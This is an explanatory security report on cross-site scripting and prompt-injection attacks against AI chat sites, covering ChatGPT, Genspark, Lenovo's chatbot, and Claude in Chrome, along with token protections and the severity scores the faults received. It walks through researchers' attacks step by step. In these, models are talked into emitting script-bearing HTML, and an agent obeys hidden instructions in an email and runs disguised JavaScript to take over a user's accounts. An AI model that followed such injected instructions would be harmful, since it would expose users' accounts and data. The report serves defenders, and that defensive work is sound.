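Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from leaving even if a prompt injection succeeds. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT acts on websites for the user. It also prevents users from approving network access for Canvas code. OpenAI described these restrictions as "deterministic", meaning they don't depend on the model detecting an attack. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says people can still upload files and share conversations, and that a malicious instruction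 in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

Check Point found a way to send data out of an HTML preview with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode on. OpenAI fixed this on 18 September 2026, and The Hacker News published the details in November in *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, said the preview consisted of nested sandboxed frames whose permissions allowed popups and let them escape the sandbox, so the new window didn't have the frame's restrictions.

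ChatGPT intercepted a preview's direct attempts to open a popup, so OpenAI evidently knew that popups were a risk. But each frame in a browser has its own copy of the function that opens windows. The preview could create another frame inside itself and use that frame's copy, which ChatGPT had not modified. The popup could then contact an outside server, and the preview could leak data by putting it in the popup's address.

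The sandbox still kept the preview from reading ChatGPT's cookies and localStorage, so the chat text had to reach the preview some other way. Allan (2026) reports in *ChatGPTs ekstra sikkerhed er usikker* that the researchers used a customised chatbot with malicious instructions. The model probably wrote the user's messages into the HTML it generated. If so, this attack needed the model during the theft itself, whereas Parameter's attack no longer needed it once the HTML existed.

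The mechanism can leak whatever is in the preview, and an older conversation would be there only if the model had access to it, for example through ChatGPT's memory. The headline of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, which refers to the victim's "entire chat history", therefore seems too strong.

Check Point also demonstrated a version that needed no click. Loupia (2026), in *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*, says it affected ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop app. This may be because web browsers usually block popups that open without a click. The attacker controlled the popup's content and could make it look like a ChatGPT update to persuade the user to download malware.

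Both attacks began in an HTML preview, but they gave the attacker different powers:

| | Parameter's attack | Check Point's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Way out of the preview | A message to the main page | A popup |
| Result | Script running as chatgpt.com | A window outside the sandbox, without the session |
| Data at risk | Anything the logged-in user could open | Chat data available to the preview |
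| Could it act as the user? | Yes | No, unless the user fell for a fake message and gave something away |
| Fixed | 26 October 2026 | 18 September 2026 |

### Where isolation held and where it failed

Isolation made account takeover much harder on ChatGPT than on Open WebUI, where script in an unsafe preview could access the session token. On ChatGPT, Goyal needed an unsafe listener, a sink and a permitted script source, all outside the preview. Check Point's researchers escaped the sandbox through a popup, but they did not gain access to the victim's session because the popup did not have ChatGPT's origin.

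The two failures require different kinds of review. The one Check Point reported was in the preview's own settings. OpenAI wanted previews to ask before contacting an outside site, but it gave them permission to open an unrestricted window and tried to compensate by replacing a function. A reviewer could have noticed the contradiction by reading the frame's permissions.

Such a review would not have found Parameter's route. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, stresses that HTML in these previews must stay tightly sandboxed, and the preview's HTML was sandboxed. The unsafe code was in a maths library that ChatGPT had loaded for something else. Giving each preview a separate domain, as Claude does, would not have helped either, because `postMessage` is designed to send messages between domains. To find the fault, a reviewer would have had to list every message listener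 in the main page, including those loaded with other features.

Lockdown Mode probably would not have stopped Parameter's attack. Goyal's script ran in ChatGPT's own page, outside the features the setting turns off. The attack arrived through a shared conversation, which the setting still allows. OpenAI warns on its help page that data may still leak through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", and this attack used one, a graph next to an HTML preview.

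## How does the attack reach another user, and has it been used?

When Positive Security reported the XSS fault in its bank's assistant, the bank first replied that the fault was "scoped only to your user" and posed no danger to other customers. That fairly described the first test, which Positive Security also considered mostly self-XSS until it delivered the payload in an invoice and a payment reference. After a further explanation, the bank accepted that the fault could affect other customers.

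Chat sites save replies, and another user or an employee may open them later, although the bank assumed in its objection that only the person who asked for a reply would ever see it. The assistant may also read records that an outsider can change.

### Sending the victim a link

An attacker can sometimes put the prompt in a link. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes how ChatGPT took a question from the web address and submitted it as soon as the user opened the link. Tenable reported this as prompt injection, not XSS, and rated it High. On a site that also displayed replies as HTML, such a link would turn self-XSS into an attack on whoever clicked it.

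An attacker can also send a link to a conversation that already contains the script. In *Wormable Stored XSS in Genspark AI Chat*, vuvannam12082005 reports that Genspark, an AI chat service, was vulnerable to this in December 2025. The tester asked the model to copy out an image tag with an error handler, without changing it or putting it in a code block. An alert box opened. It opened again when the tester reloaded the page, and again when the tester opened the conversation's share link in a private browser window, so a victim only had to open the link.

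Genspark let users choose a model, and the tester picked Gemini 3 Pro because others, such as Claude, were less likely to comply. Attackers who prepare a conversation in their own account can also choose the model and retry until it produces the reply they need. The victim then receives that saved reply, so they aren't protected even if the model refuses nine times out of ten.

The tester called the fault "wormable", meaning that an attack could spread by itself. To do so, the script would have to create a new malicious conversation in each victim's account and send it to other people. The write-up shows an alert box listing cookies and a fake login page, but not this spread or a login to somebody else's account. Genspark confirmed the fault on 17 December 2025, two days after the tester found it, and fixed it by the end of that month.

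Quarkslab, a security firm, took over an administrator's account on a site that had no share button. This happened in a red-team exercise, in which a customer pays a firm to attack its systems as a criminal would. In its account of June 2026, Quarkslab keeps the customer anonymous and repeats the attack on a mock medical assistant:

1. The attacker, who has an ordinary account, asks the model to end its reply with a frame whose address is a script.
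2. The site saves the conversation at an address that ends in a predictable ID.
3. The attacker sends this address to an administrator.
4. The administrator opens it while logged in. The server returns the conversation without checking whose it is.
5. The page renders the reply, and the script reads the administrator's session token from a cookie that lacks the HttpOnly setting.
6. The attacker uses the token to log in as the administrator.

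The missing ownership check is another insecure direct object reference, but here the attacker wanted the victim to read the attacker's own conversation. A similar check on ChatGPT had stopped Imperva's first attempt to share a malicious file.

Quarkslab's main recommendation was to encode the model's replies. It also advised the customer to add a strict CSP and an ownership check, but doesn't report whether the customer did so.

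### Renaming the victim's business

ferreiraklet's *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, also from June 2026, describes an attack that needed no link. It targeted a website for managing businesses and properties, with an assistant that answered questions about them. The site had its own notation for formatting replies, in which a colon and a tag name stood for an HTML tag, so `:b[total]` would become the word "total" in bold. The notation also accepted frames and event handlers, so a reply could run script.

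At this stage, a victim would still have had to send the tester's odd prompt. But another part of the site let users edit a business's name, and it identified each business by a simple serial number. The tester's own business was number 4148. When the tester sent an edit for number 4149, which belonged to another customer, the server accepted it. The rest followed from an ordinary question:

1. The attacker changes the name of the victim's business to a payload in the site's notation.
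2. The victim asks the assistant to show the calendar for the business.
3. The assistant looks up the business and includes its name in the answer.
4. The page turns the name into a frame, and the script in it reads an access token from localStorage.
5. The script sends the token, which is valid for 30 days, to the attacker.

The tester acted as the victim and received the token. A firewall had blocked the requests until the tester padded them with about 8 KB of filler, which can work because some firewalls inspect only the beginning of a request. The post doesn't name the company or mention a fix.

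In this attack, the assistant repeated a business name because the user had asked about the business. The hidden text in the bank's invoice, by contrast, had to get the assistant to print a strange name. Training a model to ignore instructions in data would not help much here, since the business name contained no instructions.

ferreiraklet calls the attack "zero-click", which is true in the sense that the victim does nothing unusual. However, the attacker has to wait for a question whose answer includes the name. The name would probably also look wrong elsewhere on the site, so an attentive owner might notice it first.

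### Waiting for a support agent

Customer-service chatbots often pass difficult conversations to a human employee. An attacker who wants an employee's account can therefore ask to speak to a human, and the employee will open the attacker's conversation as part of the job.

Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes such an attack on the computer maker Lenovo. It began with a prompt of about 400 characters that first asked for a laptop's specifications, then told the bot to answer in several formats, including HTML, in the order the server expected. The HTML included an image that didn't exist, with an error handler that sent the reader's cookies to an outside server. The prompt ended by insisting that the image was important for the customer's decision.

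The bot complied, and Lenovo's server saved the reply. The script ran when the conversation opened in the tester's browser. If the tester then asked for a human, the script would run again in the support agent's browser and send the agent's cookies too. With those cookies, an attacker could log in to the support system and possibly read other customers' chats.

Cybernews doesn't report logging in as an agent. It suggests that an attacker might be able to run system commands and move through Lenovo's network, but says it did not try this. Browsers don't normally let a page's script run commands on the computer, so the attacker would probably need another fault. The researchers reported the XSS fault on 22 July 2025, the day they found it, and Lenovo had mitigated it by 18 August, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*.

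A month later, Cybernews reported a similar fault at Yellow.ai, a company that sells customer-service chatbots. SC Media describes the same sequence, in which the bot writes the HTML and a later conversation with a human agent exposes the agent's cookies. Willing (2025) writes in *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports* that Yellow.ai began sanitising the bot's output but did not acknowledge the report. The company later said that the researchers had attacked an experimental demonstration on its website and that its production system had different security settings. If no human agents handled chats from that demonstration, the attack could not have taken over an agent's account.

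The bank's assistant also automatically passed one of Positive Security's test conversations to a human agent. The firm didn't test whether the agent's screen would run the script. A support desk may well use different software from the page customers see, and the company then has to make sure both display replies safely.

An uploaded file can reach a support desk without involving a model. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8349* (2025) describes a fault in Tawk Live Chat that let a visitor upload a PDF containing script through the chat window. Tawk stored the file and displayed it unsanitised when other users opened it. The entry doesn't name a version that fixes the fault.

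### Why the severity scores disagree

Most vulnerability databases use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting faults, often use a priority scale instead. The ratings for chat faults vary widely:

| Fault | How the script arrives | Rating | Source of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatterMate, a chatbot builder | Text typed into the chat | 9.3, critical | OSV's *CVE-2026-24399* (2026) |
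| Genspark | Shared conversation | "8.0+", critical | vuvannam12082005 |
| Oct8ne, a customer-service chatbot | Emailed chat transcript | 6.1 or 5.3, medium | INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11952* (2025) |
| Tawk Live Chat | Uploaded PDF | 5.3, medium | INCIBE |
| Drupal's AI module | Prompt injection in a site's articles | 10 out of 25, moderately critical | Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) |
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Shared conversation | P1, the top priority | Goyal |

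Oct8ne has two scores because INCIBE lists results from two versions of CVSS. Its 6.1 comes from version 3, as does ChatterMate's 9.3. ChatterMate's scorers judged that an attacker could seriously damage both the secrecy and the integrity of data. If they had rated both effects as low and changed nothing else, ChatterMate would also have scored 6.1.

Either judgement can be reasonable, because the damage depends on whose account the script reaches. Stealing a new user's session on a chat site may expose almost nothing, while the same script in an administrator's browser let Quarkslab take over the whole platform. Whoever scores a flaw for a vulnerability database has to choose one score to cover every installation.

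The scores also don't show whether a flaw is only self-XSS, where the script affects only the person who entered it. OSV describes a script typed into ChatterMate's chat, but not how the script would reach another user. By the bank's original reasoning, this flaw would deserve a low score, but it has the highest in the table. ChatterMate fixed it in version 1.0.9.

Drupal, whose software runs many websites, says the attack on its AI module is complex, works only in uncommon configurations, and requires broad administrative permissions. It also says no public exploit existed. Versions 1.3.13 and 1.4.8 of the module fix the fault.

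Testers tend to rate their own discoveries generously. The Genspark fault is labelled critical, but its lowest possible CVSS score is 8.0, which counts as high, and critical starts at 9.0. ferreiraklet also calls the business-name attack critical but gives no score. This is partly because chains of faults are hard to rate, since CVSS scores usually describe one fault at a time. Quarkslab considered each of the faults it found modest until it combined them.

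The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a fault in the next 30 days, but only for faults with a CVE number. ChatGPT's October fault had neither a public CVE number nor a CVSS score when ctsd's *ChatGPT-Sharelinks als XSS-Angriffsvehikel* (2026) came out, so EPSS could not rate it. Companies that run their own sites often fix a fault without requesting a CVE number, because users have nothing to install. As a result, EPSS mostly doesn't cover the largest chat sites.

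### What a bounty measures

According to KIberblick, OpenAI first rated Parameter's report P2, raised it to P1 after reproducing the attack, and paid $5,000. Willison considered the payment "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

Other payments from OpenAI don't make the price much clearer. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) reports $2,000 for a different P1 fault, which let data leak between ChatGPT users. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes a chain of faults that earned $6,500. The researchers uploaded a malicious image to OpenAI's forum and eventually got into several employees' ChatGPT accounts, from which they could reach OpenAI's internal code. This was an account takeover through an uploaded file, though by a different method. The image exploited a fault in the server's image software, and the researchers then used a fault in OpenAI's login system to get into the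 accounts. OpenAI fixed its side within about 14 hours on 25 July 2026.

OpenAI said the $6,500 covered only the fault in its own login, because its bounty rules excluded attacks on the forum. Genspark gave vuvannam12082005 a month of its Premium subscription as a bounty. Bounties depend a good deal on a programme's rules and budget, so a small one doesn't mean the fault was minor.

OpenAI runs a separate bounty programme for AI-specific risks, which accepts a prompt injection that hijacks another person's agent only if it works at least half the time. This keeps out reports of flukes, but a less reliable attack could still interest a criminal. If someone sent 1,000 invoices with a payload that worked one time in ten, and every recipient uploaded the file, the attack could reach 100 accounts.

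### Have criminals used it?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal taking over an account through XSS in an AI chat site. The attacks on DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Genspark, Lenovo and the bank were all researchers' tests. According to the Korean news report *챗GPT 공유 링크 열고 버튼 한 번 누르면 공격자 코드 실행* (송, 2026), Parameter reported no real abuse and stole conversations only between separate test accounts. But KIberblick points out that Parameter's report doesn't address whether anyone had exploited the fault earlier.

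Counts of AI incidents can include demonstrations as well as real attacks. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes the Cybernews article about Lenovo. That article describes a demonstration, and Lenovo said the researchers' disclosure let it fix the fault without putting customers at risk.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a stricter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which contains only faults that attackers have used, including some in AI software. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models, among the September 2026 additions, along with Kestra, a tool for building automated workflows, and Starlette, a tool for building web services. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11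 minutes, Amazon says*, CISA added a fault in November that attackers' AI agents had found in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images.

None of these four products is a chat site, so their presence on the list is weak evidence about XSS in chat pages. It shows that criminals look for faults in AI software and are getting faster at finding them. The list only includes faults that have a CVE number, so it would omit the October fault in ChatGPT even if somebody had exploited it. Open WebUI's faults have CVE numbers and could appear there.

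Criminals have used chat sites and their names in simpler ways. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* (2026) describes LLMShare, a campaign that the firm Push Security disclosed on 29 May 2026. The attackers published genuine ChatGPT share pages that sent people to fake downloads of OpenAI's app. Parameter's attack used the same kind of link five months later, but LLMShare relied on readers trusting the address and required no fault in ChatGPT.

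The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026) describes phishing sites that imitate AI companies' advertising tools. A person operates the sites live and collects passwords and one-time login codes through fake login windows. Positive Security cites a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers seized Instagram accounts using Meta's AI support bot. An attacker could apparently ask such a bot to send a password-reset link to the wrong address.

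These cases suggest one reason for the lack of known XSS attacks. A criminal who can take over an account by asking for access, or by copying a login page, has little need for a chain of three flaws that the company may soon fix.

### What the silence can show

If criminals had used one of these faults against many thousands of people, users would probably have complained about deleted chats or changed settings, and security firms would probably have seen many browsers sending data to the same outside server. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence against a large campaign.

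It is much weaker evidence against an attack on a few chosen people. The script runs in the victim's browser and uses their session, so its requests look much like their normal activity. Victims see no change in their accounts when someone copies their conversations. Even a victim who later learned of a leak might blame a stolen password.

We don't know how long most of these faults were open. KIberblick dates Parameter's discovery to 13 October, 13 days before the final fix, but the unsafe listener may have been in ChatGPT's page for much longer. Other customers of the bank Positive Security uses could have found the bank's fault as quickly as the firm did, and they had no duty to report it.

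Companies have better evidence than the public of whether attacks through saved content have occurred. Parameter's payload had to be in a shared conversation on OpenAI's servers, and ferreiraklet's had to be in the name of a business. A company that knows about the fault can search its records for similar text, although an attacker may have deleted it and backups may not go back far enough. If a company said it had searched and found nothing, that would be much stronger evidence that the fault had not been used than the company's current silence.

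## What can a script do with a session, and do token protections stop it?

On DeepSeek, Rehberger's script read a login token that an attacker could have used from any computer. In Parameter's attack on ChatGPT, the script requested the victim's conversations from inside the victim's browser. Both are account takeovers, but most protections for session tokens help only against the first.

Parecki, De Ryck and Waite make the same distinction in *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, which has been official internet guidance since August 2026 for web applications that get their tokens through OAuth, a widely used login standard. An attacker with a stolen token can send any request the token allows from their own machine until the token expires or someone revokes it, even if the victim closes the browser. A script that uses the session doesn't need a copy of the token, because the browser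 or the page attaches it to each request. But the script works only while the page is open, and it has to obey the site's rules about which pages may contact which servers. Parecki and colleagues therefore rank using the session as less severe than stealing the token.

On a chat site the difference may be small, because a script can copy many conversations while the user reads one, and any settings it changes stay changed.

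Attackers collect tokens for AI accounts. The Hacker News reported on 1 June 2026 that codexui-android, a web interface for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had been sending its users' login tokens to an attacker's server for about a month. This attack didn't involve XSS. The package had more than 29,000 downloads a week and was still available when the report came out.

The usual protections compare as follows:

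| Protection | Against theft of the token | Against use of the session in the victim's browser |
|---|---|---|
| HttpOnly cookie | Hides the cookie from the script | None |
| Short lifetime | Limits how long one stolen copy works | None |
| Tokens kept on the server | Leaves no access token in the page to steal | None, though the server can limit unusual activity |
| Device-bound cookie | Makes a copy useless elsewhere once it expires | None |
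| Fresh authentication | Blocks protected actions even with a valid token | Blocks protected actions, but not ordinary reading |

### Why HttpOnly stops only the theft

An HttpOnly cookie hides Ana's token from an attacker's script in her chat.example page, but the browser still attaches the cookie to the script's requests. The script can therefore fetch her conversations and send them elsewhere without seeing the token. The browser can't withhold the cookie from only the attacker's requests, because the site's own script makes requests the same way. According to Parecki and colleagues, it is commonly accepted that an application can't stop this attack once the script is running.

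HttpOnly still makes an attacker's job harder. The administrator's cookie in Quarkslab's exercise lacked it, so a short script could steal the token, and the attacker could then log in and look around. With HttpOnly, the attacker would have had to write the whole attack into the script in advance or control the script remotely while the page was open. But HttpOnly would not have helped on DeepSeek or Open WebUI, which kept their tokens in localStorage.

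### How long a stolen token works

In 2024, ChatGPT's page could request an access token from one of ChatGPT's own addresses without reading the session cookie, and a script in the page could make the same request. Masas used this method to get the token that lasted about two and a half days. Imperva reports that the token gave access to almost every part of ChatGPT's interface except the address that issued tokens, so an attacker would have had to attack the same user again to get another.

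Two and a half days was a long limit. Parecki and colleagues say that access tokens in browser applications typically last for minutes or hours. An application can use a refresh token, which lasts longer, to request a new access token. In their example, the access token expires after 10 minutes and the user has to log in again after eight hours.

Short token lifetimes work well against an attacker who steals one token and leaves. They help less if the script stays in the page and copies the current token every 10 seconds, because the attacker then always has a fresh one while the victim is online.

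Some login servers replace the refresh token each time an application uses it. If someone presents an old one, the server can detect that there are two copies and cancel both. An attacker can avoid this by using the latest token only after the victim closes the page, when no other copy is in use.

A script may also be able to get new tokens without accessing the existing ones. If a user already has a session, many login servers let an application log them in again silently in a hidden frame. The script can start such a login and send the result to the attacker, who exchanges it for a separate set of tokens. Parecki and colleagues know of no practical defence against this for an application that handles logins entirely in the browser.

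### Keeping tokens on the server

Their preferred design keeps the tokens out of the browser. The application's own server obtains and stores them, and the browser gets only an HttpOnly session cookie. When the page needs data, it sends a request to this server, which adds the token and passes the request on.

A script in the page then has no access token to steal. It can't complete a silent login either, because exchanging the result for tokens requires a secret that only the server has. But the page can still request Ana's conversations from the server, so the script can too. Since every request passes through this server, it is a good place to detect and slow down someone who suddenly starts opening hundreds of conversations.

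Parecki and colleagues strongly recommend this design for business applications and any application that handles personal data, which would include most chat sites. It costs more to run because the server has to forward all the traffic. In a cheaper version, the server keeps the refresh token but gives the page a short-lived access token. ChatGPT's 2024 arrangement looked much like this, and it allowed Masas's theft.

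### Binding a session to one device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) are a newer way to make stolen cookies useless on another computer. After login, the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys, ideally in the computer's security chip. The private key can't leave the device, and the server stores the public one. The server also issues a short-lived cookie, which the browser can renew only by signing a challenge from the server with the private key. An attacker who has copied the cookie can therefore use it only until it expires.

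Google's engineers designed DBSC mainly to counter malware that copies cookies from a computer. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports a "significant reduction" in session theft where Google used DBSC, but gives no figure.

W3C's draft standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* (DBSC, 2025) states that DBSC won't prevent temporary access by an attacker who is still on the user's device. An injected script is in much the same position, because when it sends a request with an expired cookie, the browser renews the cookie first. DBSC also protects only cookies. If a page holds a separate access token, as ChatGPT's did in 2024, the script can steal that token and the attacker can use it elsewhere.

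Browser support is incomplete. Chrome has offered DBSC on Windows since version 146 in April 2026. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025), last updated on 4 October 2026, says that DBSC was still rolling out to Chrome on macOS, that Microsoft lists it in Edge 147, and that Apple had announced nothing for Safari. Each site also has to add support on its server. Google did this for Workspace business accounts, where DBSC has been on by default in Chrome on Windows since 28 May 2026, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026).

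Browsers without DBSC, such as Firefox, keep using ordinary cookies. This fallback prevents users from losing access, but it can also hide a failure. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme describes a case at Report URI, a web security service. Straight after login, the browser loaded the account page and registered its key at the same time. The two requests overwrote each other's session data, and the record of the key was sometimes lost. The server then treated the browser as one without DBSC and accepted the cookie alone. The logs showed a successful registration and no error.

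Chrome can also fall back on its own to a site's long-lived cookie, if there is one, when the security chip is busy or the renewal address can't be reached, according to Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*. A site that keeps such a cookie therefore needs to decide what the cookie should allow without proof of the key.

### Asking the user again

A site can require a password, a passkey or a code from the user's phone right before a sensitive action. Of the protections in the table, only this one can stop a script from misusing a session it already has. It was also the last obstacle in Positive Security's attack on its bank.

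The server has to enforce the check, because a script can skip anything that only the page enforces. The script can also record a password typed into the compromised page, and it might change a payment's recipient before the user confirms, if the user doesn't see the details on another device. A confirmation on the user's phone that shows the recipient and the amount avoids both problems, provided the user reads it.

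Chat sites can't protect everything this way. People would soon stop using a site that required a code each time they opened an old conversation, so a script could still read whatever the user can. But a site could reasonably require a code before someone exports the whole history or connects a mailbox.

### When a language model directs the script

A script that has to do everything inside the victim's browser used to take a lot of work to write, because the attacker needed to know how the particular site worked and what each victim had that was worth taking. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that this is partly why XSS attacks used to just copy cookies, and that a language model removes much of that work.

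In this design, the injected script contains almost no instructions. It sends a description of the page to a model on the attacker's server, and the model replies with the next step, such as reading some text or clicking a button. The script then carries out that step and reports the result.

They tested this with Claude Sonnet 3.7 on two sites. On Twitter, the model had to find the victim's latest private messages, which took one click and some reading. On the site of an international bank, it had to send $500 to a given recipient. It went through the bank's tabs, menus and forms with 11 clicks and seven text entries. It read about a million tokens (small pieces of text), mostly because it reread the page's HTML after each change, and this cost about $3.

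Carlini and colleagues copied the model's commands into the browser's console by hand and copied the results back. They did not find or exploit an XSS vulnerability on either site. They call the model's performance reliable but don't say how many times they tried. The real bank also asks for a second confirmation before a transfer to a new recipient, so a script could not have sent the money without the user's help. A strict CSP might also have stopped the script from contacting the attacker's model.

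The experiment nevertheless makes HttpOnly look weaker than it did a few years ago. HttpOnly forces an attacker to work inside the victim's browser, but a model could already do that work for a few dollars in 2025, and current models are far more capable.

An attacker may not need a model to steal from a chat site, because every user's account has the same layout. Goyal's script used ordinary code to find and copy a ChatGPT conversation. A model would be more useful for deciding which of a thousand conversations to exploit. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's messages from a set of half a million emails from the energy company Enron, and asked who that employee was writing to. The model correctly identified one employee who was having an affair with a colleague.

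### What outlasts the token

A script can also make changes that remain after the attacker loses access. ChatGPT lets users write custom instructions, for example about their job or preferred style, which the site adds to all their conversations. Imperva pointed out in its 2024 follow-up that an attacker with a stolen token could add their own instructions. These would in effect be a prompt injection that kept working after the token expired.

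To steal data this way, the instructions had to make ChatGPT send it to an outside server. OpenAI had recently made this harder by letting ChatGPT load an outside image only if the image's address had already appeared in the conversation, so that the model couldn't put a password into a new address. But the check counted custom instructions as part of the conversation, so Masas used the instructions to list a separate image address for each possible letter and digit. If the user mentioned a password, the model would load one image per character, and the order of the requests would spell out the password on the attacker's server.

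This was slow, and Imperva thought it would be hard to steal much data without someone noticing. It also expected ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts from one conversation to another, to be vulnerable to similar attacks. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported that researchers at LayerX had planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory through Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, using a forged request and no XSS.

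If someone had attacked Ana's account this way, she would have had to not only log out and change her password but also check her custom instructions, her memories, and anything the attacker might have shared or connected. A site could help by asking users to authenticate again before such changes, or at least by telling them about the changes.

### From one account to everything it can reach

The damage also depends on what the account controls. On Open WebUI, an administrator can install Python extensions that run on the server. If a script in a file preview gains access to the administrator's session, the attacker can use it to install an extension. That extension can read other people's conversations and any keys stored on the server, and it keeps running after the administrator closes the browser or logs out.

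Ordinary accounts on commercial chat sites have no such power over the server, but people increasingly connect them to their mail, files and code. A script in ChatGPT's page can't read Gmail directly, but if the user has given ChatGPT access to Gmail, the script could start a conversation and ask ChatGPT to search the mailbox through that access.

An attacker could also leave an agent behind. The Hacker News describes AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's tool for building company agents. An employee who clicked a malicious link would unknowingly create an agent that had the employee's access to company systems and approvals switched off. The attack used another forged request, not XSS, and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026.

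### A forum image that opened employees' accounts

The Hacktron team's attack through OpenAI's forum in July 2026 is the best evidence of how far access to a chat account can spread. The team attacked a server rather than using XSS, and no script ran in an employee's browser.

1. OpenAI's public forum runs on Discourse, a popular forum program. Discourse's usual image checker couldn't read HEIC, a format common on phones, so it passed those files to other software, which used a library called libheif.
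2. The team uploaded an image that made libheif write outside the memory set aside for it. This let them run code on the forum's server and gave them administrative access.
3. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Through a fault in OpenAI's login system, the team used its control of the forum to get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several employees.
4. One employee's Codex had access to OpenAI's code on GitHub. The team used it to propose a harmless change in the company's main internal repository, and then stopped.

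The team took less than 72 hours to get from its first look at the image upload to the code. rootxharsh and colleagues write that anyone who logged in to the forum could have lost their account in the same way, along with access to connected services such as Slack and email. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI fixed its side the same day but has not publicly described the login fault. It is therefore unclear whether binding sessions to devices would have helped.

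The fault in libheif had been public since 19 May, and a corrected version was available, according to Cornelißen's *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (2026). But Discourse built its software on Debian, a version of Linux that was still supplying the vulnerable library. The team found the gap with Claude Opus 4.8. Cornelißen reports that the newer Opus 5 then built the working attack in hours instead of days.

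Discourse had a fix ready on 27 July and published instructions the next day. It also put image processing in a sandbox so a similar fault would give an attacker less access. People who run their own copy of Discourse had to rebuild it, because an ordinary update from the web interface might leave the old library in place.

### An agent that runs script on any site

XSS lets an attacker run scripts in one origin. Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model operate the user's browser, had a tool that could run JavaScript in whatever page was open. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how an attacker could take control of that tool by sending an email, even though none of the websites involved had an XSS vulnerability.

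The security firm emailed its test victim an invitation to coffee that contained hidden text and instructions inside an image. When the victim asked Claude to summarise recent emails, Claude read the message and followed the instructions. The first version only opened an alert box. Claude refused to run obviously harmful code, so the researchers had it load what looked like a common package for generating random identifiers. The package generated an identifier and also ran the rest of the attack.

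The script used the victim's Gmail session to copy the inbox. It didn't need to steal a token, so HttpOnly made no difference. In a second attack, it gave the researchers' account permission to edit every file in the victim's Google Drive. That access would have survived a password change. This attack required the victim to first approve a plan that included Google Drive among the sites Claude could use. The JavaScript tool itself needed no approval, even in the mode that was supposed to ask before acting.

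Zenity Labs then took over the victim's accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai. The researchers requested a login for each account, and the site emailed the victim a code or link. The script could read the victim's email, so it passed on the code or used the link. Asking for fresh authentication therefore didn't protect these accounts. A passkey or a code from a separate device would have been harder to intercept.

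A bank or chat site can't fix this by encoding its output, because the agent runs the script with the browser's permission. Zenity Labs reported the first part to Anthropic on 27 December 2025 and the account takeovers on 12 January 2026. The first report was closed as "informative" and the second as a duplicate, and Anthropic said the takeovers fell outside its disclosure programme. Zenity Labs said in its later write-up that the weaknesses were still there.

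## What must a web application do to keep file contents as data?

Unlike the attack on Claude in Chrome, the XSS chains depended on flaws in websites, so the sites' developers could have stopped them without making the model more resistant to prompt injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider checks in the application's code the most important protection, because these checks work even if the model follows an attacker's instructions.

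Developers can add defenses at the sink (the code that inserts file contents into the page), in how the server delivers files, and in the rules the browser applies to the whole page. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* warns that no single technique solves XSS, and the attack chains support this because they reached the page by different routes.

### Encoding depends on where the text goes

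To show text between two ordinary tags, a site has to replace ampersands, angle brackets, and double and single quotation marks. An opening angle bracket, for example, becomes `&lt;`. This works for any text, however the model came to write it, so the bank's fix did not need separate handling for Base64, invented notations or white text in invoices.

In other parts of a page, these replacements may not be enough. Suppose chat.example uses the name of Ana's file in several places:

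- In a tooltip, the name is the value of an attribute. OWASP requires quotation marks around it, because an unquoted value ends at the first space. A file name containing a space could then add a second attribute, such as an event handler.
- In a download link, the name is part of a web address. The site has to turn special characters into percent codes and then encode the result for the attribute.
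- In an event handler, HTML encoding gives no protection, because the browser turns the codes back into characters before it interprets the script. OWASP advises attaching a fixed function and passing it the name as data.

OWASP also lists places where no encoding is reliable, such as the name of a tag or the inside of an HTML comment.

Chat pages build most of their content with script, so they can use the easier option of assigning text to an element's `textContent` property. The browser then inserts the text without parsing it for tags. This doesn't keep the text as data in script and style elements, because the browser treats their contents as code.

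OWASP advises against encoding everything once in a filter that handles all incoming requests. The filter can't determine whether a piece of text will end up in a tag, a URL or a script, each of which needs different encoding. On a chat site, the filter would also run before the model had written its reply, so the reply would not be encoded.

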